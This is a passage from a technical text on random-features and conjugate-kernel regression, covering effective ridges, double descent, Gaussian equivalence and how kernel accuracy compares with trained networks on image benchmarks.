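Take one training example with target 1 and a ridge of 0.1. Suppose half of the networks give this example a similarity to itself of 0.5, and the other half 1.5. The first group predicts $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$ at the training input and the second predicts $1.5/1.6\approx0.94$, an average of 0.885. Kernel regression with the average similarity, 1, predicts $1/1.1\approx0.909$. It would need a ridge of about 0.13 to match the networks' average prediction.

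Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, calculated this effect for any training set. If $\lambda$ is the ridge that goes with the empirical kernel, the average prediction of networks with $N$ random features is close to kernel regression with a larger effective ridge $\tilde\lambda$, which solves

$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda+\frac{\tilde\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{d_i}{d_i+\tilde\lambda}.$$

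Here $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel table on the training inputs. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{d_i}{d_i+\tilde\lambda}=N\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\tilde\lambda}\Big).$$

Each term on the left is the fraction of one pattern that the regression recovers, so the sum counts the patterns it learns. A network with $N$ neurons cannot fit more than $N$ independent patterns, and the effective ridge is large enough to keep the sum below $N$.

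Without an explicit ridge, the effective ridge is zero if there are at least as many neurons as examples, and the average prediction over random draws of the neurons exactly equals that of ridgeless kernel regression. With fewer neurons than examples, the effective ridge is positive.

As an example, let 100 training inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0 to the others, with targets of $+1$ or $-1$. All the $d_i$ equal 1, so the equation for $\tilde\lambda$ becomes quadratic. The table also lists how much the prediction varies between networks at a new input that has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to all the training inputs, where kernel regression predicts 0.

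| Neurons | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective ridge for $\lambda=0.01$ | 3.01 | 1.02 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Fraction of each target recovered | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation at the new input, $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.13 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation at the new input, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

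The network therefore needs a smaller ridge than the kernel regression it imitates. With 200 neurons, an explicit ridge of 0.005 produces an effective ridge of 0.01.

Jacot and colleagues tested the formula on 100 images of handwritten sevens and nines, using a Gaussian kernel. The averaged networks had almost exactly the same test error as kernel regression at the effective ridge. Their theorem makes no assumption about where the data come from, but it assumes that the features are Gaussian, which the activations of ReLU neurons are not.

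### The error peak

A single network does not make the average prediction. Given the activations on the training inputs, Jacot and colleagues show that its prediction at a new input is Gaussian, with variance

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{N}\Big(k(x,x)-k(x)^\top K^{-1}k(x)\Big),$$

where $\theta$ lists the trained readout weights, scaled so that the output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j\theta_jh_j(x)$. The bracket is the variance of the noise-free Gaussian process posterior, which does not depend on $N$. The scatter between networks is therefore largest where the trained readout weights are large.

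They are largest when there are about as many neurons as examples. At $N=n$, exactly one readout fits all the targets, and a square random matrix usually shrinks some direction almost to zero. Fitting the targets along that direction takes huge weights. With more neurons, many readouts fit, and the minimum-norm solution avoids the extreme ones. With far fewer, the readout cannot fit all the targets, so it doesn't need extreme weights. In the example without a ridge, the variance at the new input is $N/(n-N)$ when $N<n$ and $n/(N-n)$ when $N>n$.

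This contradicts the textbook picture, in which test error falls and then rises as a model grows, so the best model is fairly small. Belkin and colleagues argued in 2019 that the error of many models falls again after the peak, a shape they called double descent. Their evidence was mostly experimental. Mei and Montanari then derived the whole curve for a network with one frozen hidden layer in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019). They assumed that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, that the target is a linear function plus an optional random nonlinear part, and that $N$, $n$ and the input dimension $d$ grow in proportion.

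For a noiseless linear target and three examples per input dimension, their formula has a sharp peak at $N=n$, and simulations with ReLU neurons matched it closely. The randomness of the hidden weights is enough to cause this peak, whereas in ordinary linear regression it comes entirely from noise in the targets.

A ridge lowers the peak, as the last row of the table shows. Mei and Montanari found that with the best ridge for each width, the peak disappears and the test error falls steadily as neurons are added. In their setting the infinitely wide layer is always the best one, so no frozen layer can do better than the conjugate kernel. If the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the best ridge for very wide layers is vanishingly small, and a model that fits its training data almost exactly is optimal.

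### When width, data and dimension grow together

The kernel's behavior in high dimensions helps explain why no ridge is needed. In the proportional regime, where $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow at fixed ratios, the inputs and the finite width each produce an effect that is absent if the width goes to infinity first and the inputs stay fixed.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.03, and its square is 0.001. In the power series of the dual activation, $\hat\phi(\rho)=\sum_ka_k^2\rho^k$, only the constant and the linear term then matter for two different inputs. For an input compared with itself, $\rho=1$ and all the terms count. The kernel table is therefore approximately

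$$C\approx a_0^2\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+a_1^2\,G+a_*^2\,I,\qquad a_*^2=\hat\phi(1)-a_0^2-a_1^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is a table of ones and $G$ contains the cosines between the raw inputs. The quadratic terms are of size $1/d$. Their average only changes the constant, and their fluctuations are too small to affect the eigenvalues, even when added up over $n$ examples.

For scaled ReLU neurons, $a_0^2=0.318$, $a_1^2=0.5$ and $a_*^2=0.182$. The last term adds 0.182 to the kernel matrix's diagonal, as a ridge would. Because of this effect, which Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularisation, a very wide layer may need no explicit ridge.

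The approximation also limits what the kernel can learn. A prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, and each similarity is a constant plus a multiple of $x_i\cdot x$, so the prediction is a linear function of $x$ whatever the targets are. If the target has a nonlinear part, the test error is at least the mean square of that part. The nonlinear activation contributes only a bias and some extra ridge regularization.

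Mei and Montanari cite a more general 2019 theorem by Ghorbani and colleagues. If the number of examples lies between $d^k$ and $d^{k+1}$, and not too close to either, an infinitely wide frozen layer learns only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree $k$. With unlimited data, a layer learns only that same part if its number of neurons lies in that range. This is again because the number of harmonics rises steeply with the degree and soon exceeds the number of examples.

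These results hold for inputs spread evenly over all directions. Images are not spread this way, and the cosines between them are often large, so the linear-only limit doesn't apply to a kernel trained on photographs or handwritten digits.

The same expansion suggests a much simpler model of the random features. Replace the activation of neuron $j$, which has hidden weights $u_j$, by

$$a_0+a_1\,u_j\cdot x+a_*\,\xi_j(x),$$

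where $\xi_j(x)$ is fresh Gaussian noise for every neuron and every input. These features have the same mean and approximately the same covariance as the real ones. Mei and Montanari found that in the proportional regime they also give the same test error, a property called Gaussian equivalence. The neuron's nonlinearity acts like noise that the readout cannot use.

*Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* proves a version that holds the training and test inputs fixed. It replaces the activations with Gaussian variables that have the same second moments on those inputs, and allows any activation function and any labels as long as the norms of the feature matrices stay bounded on average. This version doesn't turn the network into a linear model, because it keeps the actual similarities between the inputs. It also gives some support to Jacot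 and colleagues' Gaussian assumption, at least when $N$ and $n$ are both large and of similar size.

Both the inputs and a finite width spread out the eigenvalues of the kernel table. For an infinitely wide ReLU layer and random inputs with $n=d/4$, the eigenvalues of $G$ lie between 0.25 and 2.25, so those of the conjugate kernel lie between about 0.31 and 1.31, apart from one large eigenvalue of about $0.318n$ that comes from the constant term. A layer of finite width spreads them further, as in the example with the identity matrix. Pennington and Worah calculated the resulting distribution for one hidden layer in 2017. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) extends the calculation to deep networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples, and describes the extra spread as "high-dimensional noise" that the infinite-width analysis misses.

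For a deep network with very wide layers, depth changes only the coefficients of the approximation to the kernel table. Composing the ReLU's dual with itself lowers $a_1^2$ from 0.5 to 0.302 after two layers and 0.200 after three. The self-induced ridge relative to the linear term, $a_*^2/a_1^2$, rises from 0.36 to 0.68 and then 0.97. Extra frozen layers therefore only regularise the linear fit more strongly, and don't help such a network learn nonlinear functions of evenly spread inputs. For layers of finite width, *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends the exact analysis of frozen features to several hidden layers.

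### A formula without a limit

The proportional regime is an idealisation, because with 784 pixels, 50,000 examples and 4,000 neurons it isn't clear which ratios should stay fixed. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) gives a formula for the test error that doesn't require this choice. The formula depends on the number of neurons, the number of examples, the ridge, the noise level, the kernel's eigenvalues $\mu_k$ over the data distribution, and the target's coefficients $\beta_k$ in the matching eigenfunctions. Its relative error is typically of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithms.

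Two special cases show how it works. With unlimited neurons, the formula uses an effective ridge $\nu$ that solves

$$\sum_k\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\nu}+\frac{\lambda}{\nu}=n.$$

With unlimited data, the equation is

$$\sum_k\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_k+\nu}=N,\qquad\text{and the test error is}\qquad \sum_k\beta_k^2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu_k+\nu}.$$

Without an explicit ridge, the two equations for $\nu$ are the same except that one has $n$ where the other has $N$. Having too few neurons limits the model in much the same way as having too few examples.

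The formula contains the earlier results for the proportional regime as special cases, including Mei and Montanari's. It also gives the height of the peak at $N=n$, which grows like $1/\sqrt\lambda$ as the ridge shrinks. Defilippis and colleagues found that it matched simulations with error-function neurons on 300 images of clothing very closely. The proof requires certain sums over the eigenfunctions to stay close to their averages. They acknowledge that many nonlinear models violate this condition, but they expect the formula to hold much more widely.

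### The fewest neurons that match the kernel

With an accurate formula for the error, the question of how many neurons are enough has a sharp answer. Suppose the eigenvalues fall like $k^{-\alpha}$ and the squared coefficients of the target like $k^{-(1+2\alpha r)}$. A larger $r$ means a smoother target, and $r=\frac12$ marks the edge of the kernel's function space. For $r$ up to 1, the best possible test error falls like $n^{-2\alpha r/(2\alpha r+1)}$. Defilippis and colleagues calculated the smallest number of neurons that achieves this:

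$$N\sim n^{\frac{2\alpha r+1-\alpha}{2\alpha r+1}}\ \text{ for } \tfrac12\le r\le1,\qquad N\sim n^{\frac{1}{2\alpha r+1}}\ \text{ for } r<\tfrac12.$$

Rudi and Rosasco had shown that $n^{(\alpha-1+2r)/(2\alpha r+1)}$ neurons suffice for $r$ between $\frac12$ and 1, but not that so many are necessary. For $\alpha=2$ and $r=\frac12$, the new exponent is 1/3 and the old one 2/3. With a million examples, that means about 100 neurons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two exponents agree at $r=1$. They also agree when the eigenvalues decay as slowly as possible ($\alpha$ close to 1), so the worst-case requirement of about $\sqrt n$ neurons at $r=\frac12$ still holds.

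The exponent 1/3 follows from the equation for unlimited data. If $\alpha=2$, its solution $\nu$ shrinks like $N^{-2}$, and at $r=\frac12$ the error from having too few neurons shrinks at the same rate, up to a logarithm. The error from having too few examples shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$. The two rates are equal at $N=n^{1/3}$, and adding more neurons beyond that does not improve the overall rate.

Almost all random draws from the network's own Gaussian process lie outside the function space ($r<\frac12$). Such a draw has $2r$ just below $1-1/\alpha$, so it narrowly missed the earlier guarantees for random features, which covered rough targets only if $2r+1/\alpha$ was at least 1. Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, replaced the 1 in this condition with an index between $1/\alpha$ and 1 that measures how strongly the kernel's eigenfunctions can spike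 at single inputs. In the best case the index equals $1/\alpha$, and the guarantee holds for every $r$ between 0 and 1.

The ReLU kernel on the ordinary sphere is an example of the best case, since all points on a sphere are equivalent. There $\alpha=2.5$, and a random draw has $r$ just below 0.3. If the hidden weights are also spread evenly over directions, the required number of neurons grows like $n^{0.4}$, which is about 250 for a million examples. Without any assumption about how well the random weights suit the data, Wang's guarantee requires slightly more neurons than examples for such a target, so the random features no longer save computation.

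Wang also weakened the assumption about noise. Earlier theorems required noise with light tails, such as Gaussian noise. Wang's requires only a finite third moment, which allows occasional extreme errors in the targets, as in financial returns during a crash. The error rate and the number of neurons match those of earlier work up to logarithms, so the advance is that the theorem covers more problems. However, the rate may hold only for larger samples than before, and the features still have to be bounded, as in Rudi and Rosasco's theorem.

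## How the kernel's predictions compare with those of trained networks

The conjugate kernel depends on a network's architecture and the distribution of its random weights, but not on anything the hidden layers learn. This makes it a natural baseline for trained networks. One can compare regression using an architecture's kernel with a network of that architecture trained on the same data. The difference in accuracy estimates what feature learning adds.

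The estimate is rough. A trained network of finite width keeps some randomness from its starting weights, which adds error, while regression with the exact kernel averages this randomness away. A kernel can therefore score higher than a network that has learned useful features, because the network is noisier. Practitioners also train networks with techniques that have no counterpart in kernel regression, such as penalties on the hidden weights. The first comparisons mixed these effects, and researchers did not separate them until 2020.

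### Fully connected networks in 2017

Lee and colleagues compared the deep NNGP kernel with trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the networks on squared error with Adam and without dropout, using an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate and initialisation variances. They chose the networks' depth and width, and the kernel's depth and two variances, by accuracy on held-out validation images. Both methods predicted ten numbers per image, with targets of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the others. The table gives the test accuracies in percent for ReLU.

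| Training images | MNIST, network | MNIST, kernel | CIFAR-10, network | CIFAR-10, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.52 | 92.79 | 32.25 | 36.08 |
| 10,000 | 97.71 | 97.65 | 45.45 | 47.80 |
| 50,000 (CIFAR-10: 45,000) | 98.64 | 98.75 | 53.13 | 55.66 |

With the largest CIFAR-10 training set, the kernel classified about 250 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the trained network did. Its lead was larger for tanh, with 55.6 percent accuracy against 50.3 percent. On MNIST it led by only 11 images, which could easily be chance.

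This result surprised people because the usual explanation for the success of deep networks was that they learn their own representation of the data. The kernel's features are fixed before any labels are used, yet Lee and colleagues found "no salient performance advantage" from learning them. The trained networks also approached the kernel's accuracy as they got wider. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 180 networks with five hidden layers, all of which classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The widest generalised best, so taking the infinite-width limit did not seem to hurt generalisation.

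Lee and colleagues also found that the kernel's predictive variance closely matched its actual error when they sorted the test images by predicted error and averaged over groups of 100.

But both methods in that comparison were weak, because neither the kernel nor a fully connected network can use the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. If you shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, the inner products between images don't change, so the kernel's predictions stay exactly the same, and a fully connected network learns just as well on average. The best architectures for images do use the arrangement of pixels, and the comparison came out differently for them.

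### Convolutional networks

Daniely, Frostig, Gupta and Singer tried convolutional kernels earlier in 2017, in *Random Features for Compositional Kernels*. They drew a million random features whose average product approximates the kernel of a given architecture, and trained a linear model on them for 120 passes through CIFAR-10, with random crops, flips and changes of brightness. For the deeper convolutional kernels, the features tend to combine nearby pixels, as a convolutional network does. Even so, the trained convolutional networks were consistently more accurate than the kernels. This experiment alone could not show how much of the gap came from approximating the kernels.

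Using exact kernels, Novak and colleagues raised the NNGP kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.1 percent in 2018, with a convolutional architecture that has no pooling. Their best fully connected kernel reached 59.9 percent. In 2020 a team at Google compared three ReLU architectures on CIFAR-10 in a much more systematic study, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. One was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two had eight convolutional layers of 512 channels, and only one of them averaged over all image positions (pooling) before the readout.

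The team trained the base networks with a small learning rate and no penalty on the weights, the conditions under which the theory of wide networks should apply. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with the better result where the team tried two ways of scaling the weights.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, all layers trained | 47.8 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
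| Average of 64 base networks | 58.1 | 71.3 | 85.2 |
| NTK | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| NNGP kernel | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| NNGP kernel, whitened and augmented images | 62.4 | 73.2 | 84.8 |
| Best network, augmented images | 69.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 |

Whitening here means a preprocessing step that reduces the correlations between pixels. Augmentation adds flipped and shifted copies of the training images.

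The first two rows largely explain the surprising 2017 result. The kernel is almost 11 points ahead of a single fully connected network, but the average of 64 such networks, differing only in their random initialization, comes within half a point of the kernel. So the kernel's lead came mostly from the noise in a single network's predictions. Subtracting the network's initial function from its output removes part of that noise, and this raised a single network's accuracy from 47.8 to 53.2 percent.

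The last row reverses the 2017 result. With augmented images, a large learning rate, a weight penalty and early stopping, the fully connected network beats its kernel by 7 points, and the convolutional network without pooling beats its kernel by more than 12.

Some of this gain comes from techniques that move the hidden layers away from their random values. For the convolutional network without pooling or augmentation, a weight penalty alone raised the accuracy from 60.7 to 61.3 percent. Adding early stopping raised it to 75.9 percent, and also using a larger learning rate raised it to 77.5 percent. The best kernel for this architecture reached 69.8 percent on the same unaugmented images. An ordinary weight penalty pulls every weight towards zero, including the hidden ones, so the features have to change during training. In kernel regression, the ridge penalty acts only on the readout for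 the conjugate kernel, and for the NTK it pulls the weights towards their starting values.

The team also found that sharing filters across the image helped only networks far from the kernel limit. Novak and colleagues had proved that filter sharing doesn't change the kernel if there is no pooling, so the team measured accuracy on test images shifted by a few pixels. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network. A narrower network with 128 channels, trained with a weight penalty, lost accuracy much more slowly.

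### The NNGP kernel against the NTK

In the 2020 study, the NNGP kernel was usually more accurate than the NTK on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, provided that each kernel had its own well-chosen ridge, even though only the NTK accounts for the training of the hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 the differences were mostly a percentage point or less. With augmented images, the NNGP kernel was ahead by 0.9 points for the fully connected architecture, 2.7 for the convolutional architecture without pooling and 1.1 for the one with pooling. It also takes about half as much memory and computation as the NTK.

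The ridge and numerical precision both affect this comparison. At around 10,000 examples, the smallest eigenvalues of the pooling kernels are smaller than the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, so the team used 64-bit numbers.

The extra terms in the NTK represent the training of hidden layers in the lazy regime, and they don't improve accuracy on these data sets. Any accuracy the best networks gain from training their hidden layers therefore doesn't come from the lazy regime.

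### Random features against pretrained ones

A more direct way to measure the value of learned features is to change only the hidden weights and train only the readout each time. *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) does this with four standard image networks and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. It compares random hidden weights with weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs.

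| Network | Random hidden layers (%) | Pretrained hidden layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 24.2 | 57.6 |
| VGG16 | 29.3 | 56.6 |
| ResNet18 | 37.7 | 67.2 |
| DenseNet161 | 51.7 | 72.5 |

The gap is 21 to 33 points, but it overstates what feature learning adds on a given data set, because the pretrained features also carry information from a million other images. The comparison also understates the conjugate kernel's accuracy, because ResNet18 has only 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, far too few to approximate a kernel on 10,000 examples. Lee and colleagues' fully connected kernel reached 47.8 percent with that many images, a higher accuracy than three of these four random networks.

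Bachmann and colleagues used the experiment to test a convenient property of kernel regression. If you remove example $i$ from the training set and predict it from the rest, the error is

$$\frac{y_i-\hat f(x_i)}{1-A_{ii}},\qquad A=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where $\hat f$ is the predictor trained on all the examples. One fit therefore gives the error on every left-out example, and no separate test set is needed. For the random ResNet18 this estimate was 37.1 percent accuracy, compared with 37.7 on real test images, and it was about as good for the pretrained features.

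### Millions of examples, and what they cost

By 2020 the best fixed kernels came from the "Myrtle" architecture, a plain stack of small convolutions with a few pooling layers in between. In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020), Shankar, Fang and colleagues reported that, with flips as the only augmentation, a trained network of this type reached 93 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their best kernel reached 89.8 percent. The kernel's score is slightly inflated because they tuned it on the test set, as *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* points out.

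Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, tested whether more data would close the remaining gap. Trained networks routinely see many altered copies of each image, but earlier kernel studies could handle only a few. They expanded the 50,000 training images to a million with random flips, crops and changes of colour and contrast, and solved a single regression on all of them. A tuned Myrtle kernel reached 91.2 percent accuracy, the highest published for a pure kernel method at the time. The study covers both NNGP kernels and NTKs, so its results are about fixed infinite-width kernels in general, not the conjugate kernel in particular.

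A trained Myrtle network with augmentation had reached 96.0 percent three years earlier, making fewer than half as many errors as the kernel. On CIFAR-10.1, a harder set of 2,000 new test images, the gap was larger, with the network at 89.8 percent and the kernel at 79.4. Models pretrained on hundreds of millions of other images have exceeded 99 percent on CIFAR-10 since about 2020.

The kernels kept improving with more data. Adlam and colleagues also used CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Test error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude, and it fell faster for more elaborate architectures. With two million of these images, the fully connected kernel reached 69.9 percent accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set. With 1.6 million, a Myrtle kernel reached 89.1 percent, about the same as the 89.0 percent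 of a ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-5m. Because the architectures differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature learning, but it does show that a fixed kernel can reach high accuracy.

The computation has two parts, and the first is building the table of similarities between images. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, this takes less than a minute on one GPU with a Gaussian kernel and around 300 GPU hours with a Myrtle kernel. The kernel with pooling over the whole image took about 1,200 GPU hours in the 2020 study, because every pair of images requires about a million similarities between positions. A million augmented images make nearly 280 times as many pairs as 60,000 do, so the table would take some 80,000 GPU hours at the Myrtle kernel's speed. A single GPU can train a network of this kind in hours or less.

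The second part is solving the regression. An exact solution takes about $n^3/3$ multiplications. That is $4\times10^{13}$ for 50,000 examples, which is easy, but a million times as many for five million. Adlam and colleagues instead used conjugate gradients, which improves an approximate solution step by step and only has to multiply the table by a vector at each step. For five million examples, the table filled about 100 terabytes of disk. Approximations that need less computation, such as keeping only 50,000 reference examples, were much less accurate.

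For kernels with pooling, the work per pair of images also grows with the square of the number of pixels. The usual ImageNet resolution has 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10, so each pair takes about 2,400 times as much computation. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 smaller images in 200 classes, Adlam and colleagues' kernel reached 44.7 percent accuracy. Networks trained without augmentation had scored 43.1 percent (a ResNet-18) and 45.4 percent (a ConvMixer) in 2022.

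Fixed kernels looked best on data for which nobody had found an especially good architecture. Adlam and colleagues predicted how mutations change the function of a viral protein and measured how well their predicted ranking matched the laboratory ranking. Their kernel beat the best published result on three of six ways of splitting the data and fell short on the other three. On a benchmark of molecules, the kernel of a simple graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for comparable trained graph networks and 0.301 for the best published model as of January 2023.

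### Ranking architectures before training them

If a kernel reflects its architecture's strengths, it might help researchers choose between architectures. Neural architecture search tests thousands of designs and usually has to train each one, at least briefly. In *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried ranking designs by the kernels of the untrained networks, using a public collection of about 423,000 convolutional networks. Other researchers had already trained all of them on CIFAR-10, so the true ranking was known.

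Most of these designs have no exact kernel formula, so Park and colleagues averaged the empirical conjugate kernels of up to 32 random draws of each network. They used the averaged kernel for regression on 100 to 8,000 training images, tried 20 values of the ridge, and ranked the architectures by validation accuracy.

The kernel takes much less computation because no network has to be trained. One pass of an image through an average network in the collection takes about 2.5 billion operations, so a single random draw on 4,000 images takes about $10^{13}$. Training for four epochs (passes through the 40,000 training images) takes about $8\times10^{14}$. Park and colleagues found that the kernel's ranking agreed with the true ranking as well as a ranking after four or twelve epochs of training did, with less than a tenth of the computation.

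The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is the fraction of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. On a sample of 1,000 networks, with only 100 training images, tau was 0.336 for the NNGP kernel and 0.315 for the NTK. A tau of 0.336 means that about two thirds of the pairs are in the right order, so the NNGP kernel's ranking is informative, but only weakly. That ranking also had little to do with the number of weights in a network, which is itself a strong predictor in this collection.

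The kernel is much better for ruling out bad networks than for finding the best ones. Park and colleagues could discard the 70 percent of networks with the lowest kernel scores, train the rest for a short time, and find a network as good as if they had started with all of them. Discarding 90 percent was no better than discarding at random. In a second collection, of networks for ImageNet, nearly all the networks were good, and the best of the ten with the highest kernel scores was worse than the best of ten random ones.

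Many of the good networks that the kernel missed had few or no residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Such networks do badly early in training and catch up later. The kernel is measured at initialisation, before that improvement, so it is unsurprising that it underrates them.

### Does gradient descent find what random weights already favour?

The comparisons so far concern accuracy. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues asked whether a trained network also ends up at the same individual functions as the prior over random weights would suggest. If so, networks generalise mostly because of their architecture and random weights, and SGD only has to find a function that fits the training data.

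A "function" here is the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed, finite set of inputs. Each function $f$ that labels the training set $S$ correctly has two probabilities. $P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S)$ is the probability that SGD ends at $f$ when it trains a randomly initialised network until the network makes no errors on $S$. You can estimate it by training the network many times and counting how often SGD ends at $f$. $P_{\text B}(f|S)$ is the probability that a network with random weights computes $f$, given that it labels $S$ correctly.

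Counting does not work for the second probability. If a random network's labels were coin flips, it would get 100 binary labels right once in about $10^{30}$ draws. The kernel offers a way round this. For a very wide network, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with the NNGP kernel as their covariance, and with two classes the label is the sign of the output. So $P(f)$ is the probability that a Gaussian vector has a particular pattern of signs, and

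$$P_{\text B}(f|S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the same kind of probability for the training inputs alone.

Take the earlier example, with training inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ labelled $+$ and $-$, and a test input at 30° to the first and 60° to the second. For three Gaussians with mean zero and correlations $\rho_{12}$, $\rho_{13}$ and $\rho_{23}$, the probability that all three are positive is

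$$\frac18+\frac{\arcsin\rho_{12}+\arcsin\rho_{13}+\arcsin\rho_{23}}{4\pi}.$$

To get the pattern we want, we flip the sign of the second training output, which makes its correlations −0.318 with the first training output and −0.609 with the test output. The correlation between the first training output and the test output stays at 0.881. The formula gives 0.133 for the function that labels the test input $+$. The two training labels alone have probability 0.199, so this function's posterior probability is $0.133/0.199\approx0.67$. Regression on the same example gave a positive prediction in about 89 percent of draws. The results differ because regression requires the outputs to equal $+1$ and $-1$, while here only their signs matter.

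No such formula exists for hundreds of inputs. The usual approximation is expectation propagation, which replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until they converge.

Mingard and colleagues ran this comparison for several standard networks and data sets. A tiny fraction of the possible functions had nearly all of the probability under random weights, and SGD mostly found these same functions. Even among these, a function's probability under random weights correlated strongly with the probability that SGD found it. They conclude that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser" and is not the main source of the networks' preference for simple functions that generalise. They describe differences between optimisers as second-order effects.

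The evidence for this conclusion is limited to common functions, because training runs can only measure the probability of functions that turn up repeatedly. The probabilities also span many orders of magnitude, so two sets of them can correlate very well and still differ several-fold for individual functions. That is enough to change the test accuracy by a few points, which is roughly the difference between one optimiser or learning rate and another in practice.

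Another problem is that a kernel estimate of $P_{\text B}$ describes a network that learns no features. At infinite width, conditioning on a finite data set changes only the readout and leaves the hidden weights with their original random distribution. If SGD sampled from the distribution the kernel gives, trained networks would be about as accurate as draws from the NNGP posterior, which are usually less accurate than the posterior mean. But on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network without pooling reached 77.5 percent accuracy without augmentation, and the best kernel reached only 69.8 percent. The two distributions therefore can't be the same for that network and training method.

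This objection leaves open whether SGD approximates the posterior of the actual, finite network, whose hidden layers do change when you condition on data, and the kernel cannot settle that question. The theory of very wide networks doesn't predict exact agreement either, because full training produces a Gaussian process that is not the posterior of any model, so the approximate agreement that Mingard and colleagues measured is about as close as one could hope for.

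### A challenge from 2025

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, argued that the equivalence between trained networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice. They drew targets at random from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so the data should have suited the theory perfectly. Each of 50 trials had 1,000 examples with 15 input variables, and two thirds of the examples were used for training. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons by SGD with a learning rate of 0.002.

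| Method | Error with one hidden layer | Error with two |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK regression | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NNGP regression | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors on the test examples. A Laplacian kernel, which is not derived from a network, had an error of 0.104. Liu and colleagues point out that the networks' errors are about three times the kernels', that a second layer helped the networks but not the kernels, and that the NNGP kernel did as well as the NTK. They write that the last result should be impossible, because the NNGP kernel describes networks that have learned nothing from data.

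That last argument is mistaken. The NNGP kernel describes untrained networks, but regression with it uses all the training targets and gives the predictions of a network in which only the readout is trained. Two similar kernels can make similar predictions without contradicting either theorem. In the example with two training points, the kernels' predictions were 0.40 and 0.39.

The threefold gap is more serious. Part of it must come from the random starting function, which kernel regression leaves out, but the theory limits the size of this part. The NTK is the NNGP kernel plus other kernels, so the variance of whatever remains of the starting function after training is at most that of the NTK's own prediction error. The two errors are independent, so a very wide and fully trained network should have an error of at most $\sqrt2\times0.063\approx0.089$, far below the measured 0.207.

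Incomplete training is a likely cause. The one-layer network trained for 3,000 epochs. If each step used a single example, the training time $\eta t$ was about $0.002\times3{,}000=6$, and an error pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 would still have had $e^{-0.6}\approx55$ percent of its starting size. Averaging the loss over larger batches would have left even more of the error. The two-layer network trained for 6,000 epochs, so its 7 percent lower error may come from the longer training rather than the extra layer.

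Other experiments found much better agreement. The 2019 test with a hundred wide tanh networks matched the NTK formula at every stage of training. In *Neural Tangents* (2019), Novak and colleagues trained a hundred networks with 2,048 neurons per layer and an error-function activation. The average and spread of the networks' predictions closely matched the exact infinite-width calculation. The problems in these experiments were small enough that it is feasible to train until the errors vanish. Liu and colleagues' networks were wider but still fell far from the prediction, so width alone does not guarantee the kernel's accuracy if training stops early.

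## Where trained networks leave the kernel behind

On CIFAR-10, a well-tuned convolutional network without pooling beat its own kernel by more than 12 percentage points. The gap is hard to explain because nobody can write down the function that assigns labels to photographs. Theorists therefore study much simpler targets, such as the output of a single neuron, where they can prove that a fixed kernel does worse than a trained network and follow how training produces the improvement.

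### The cost of one neuron

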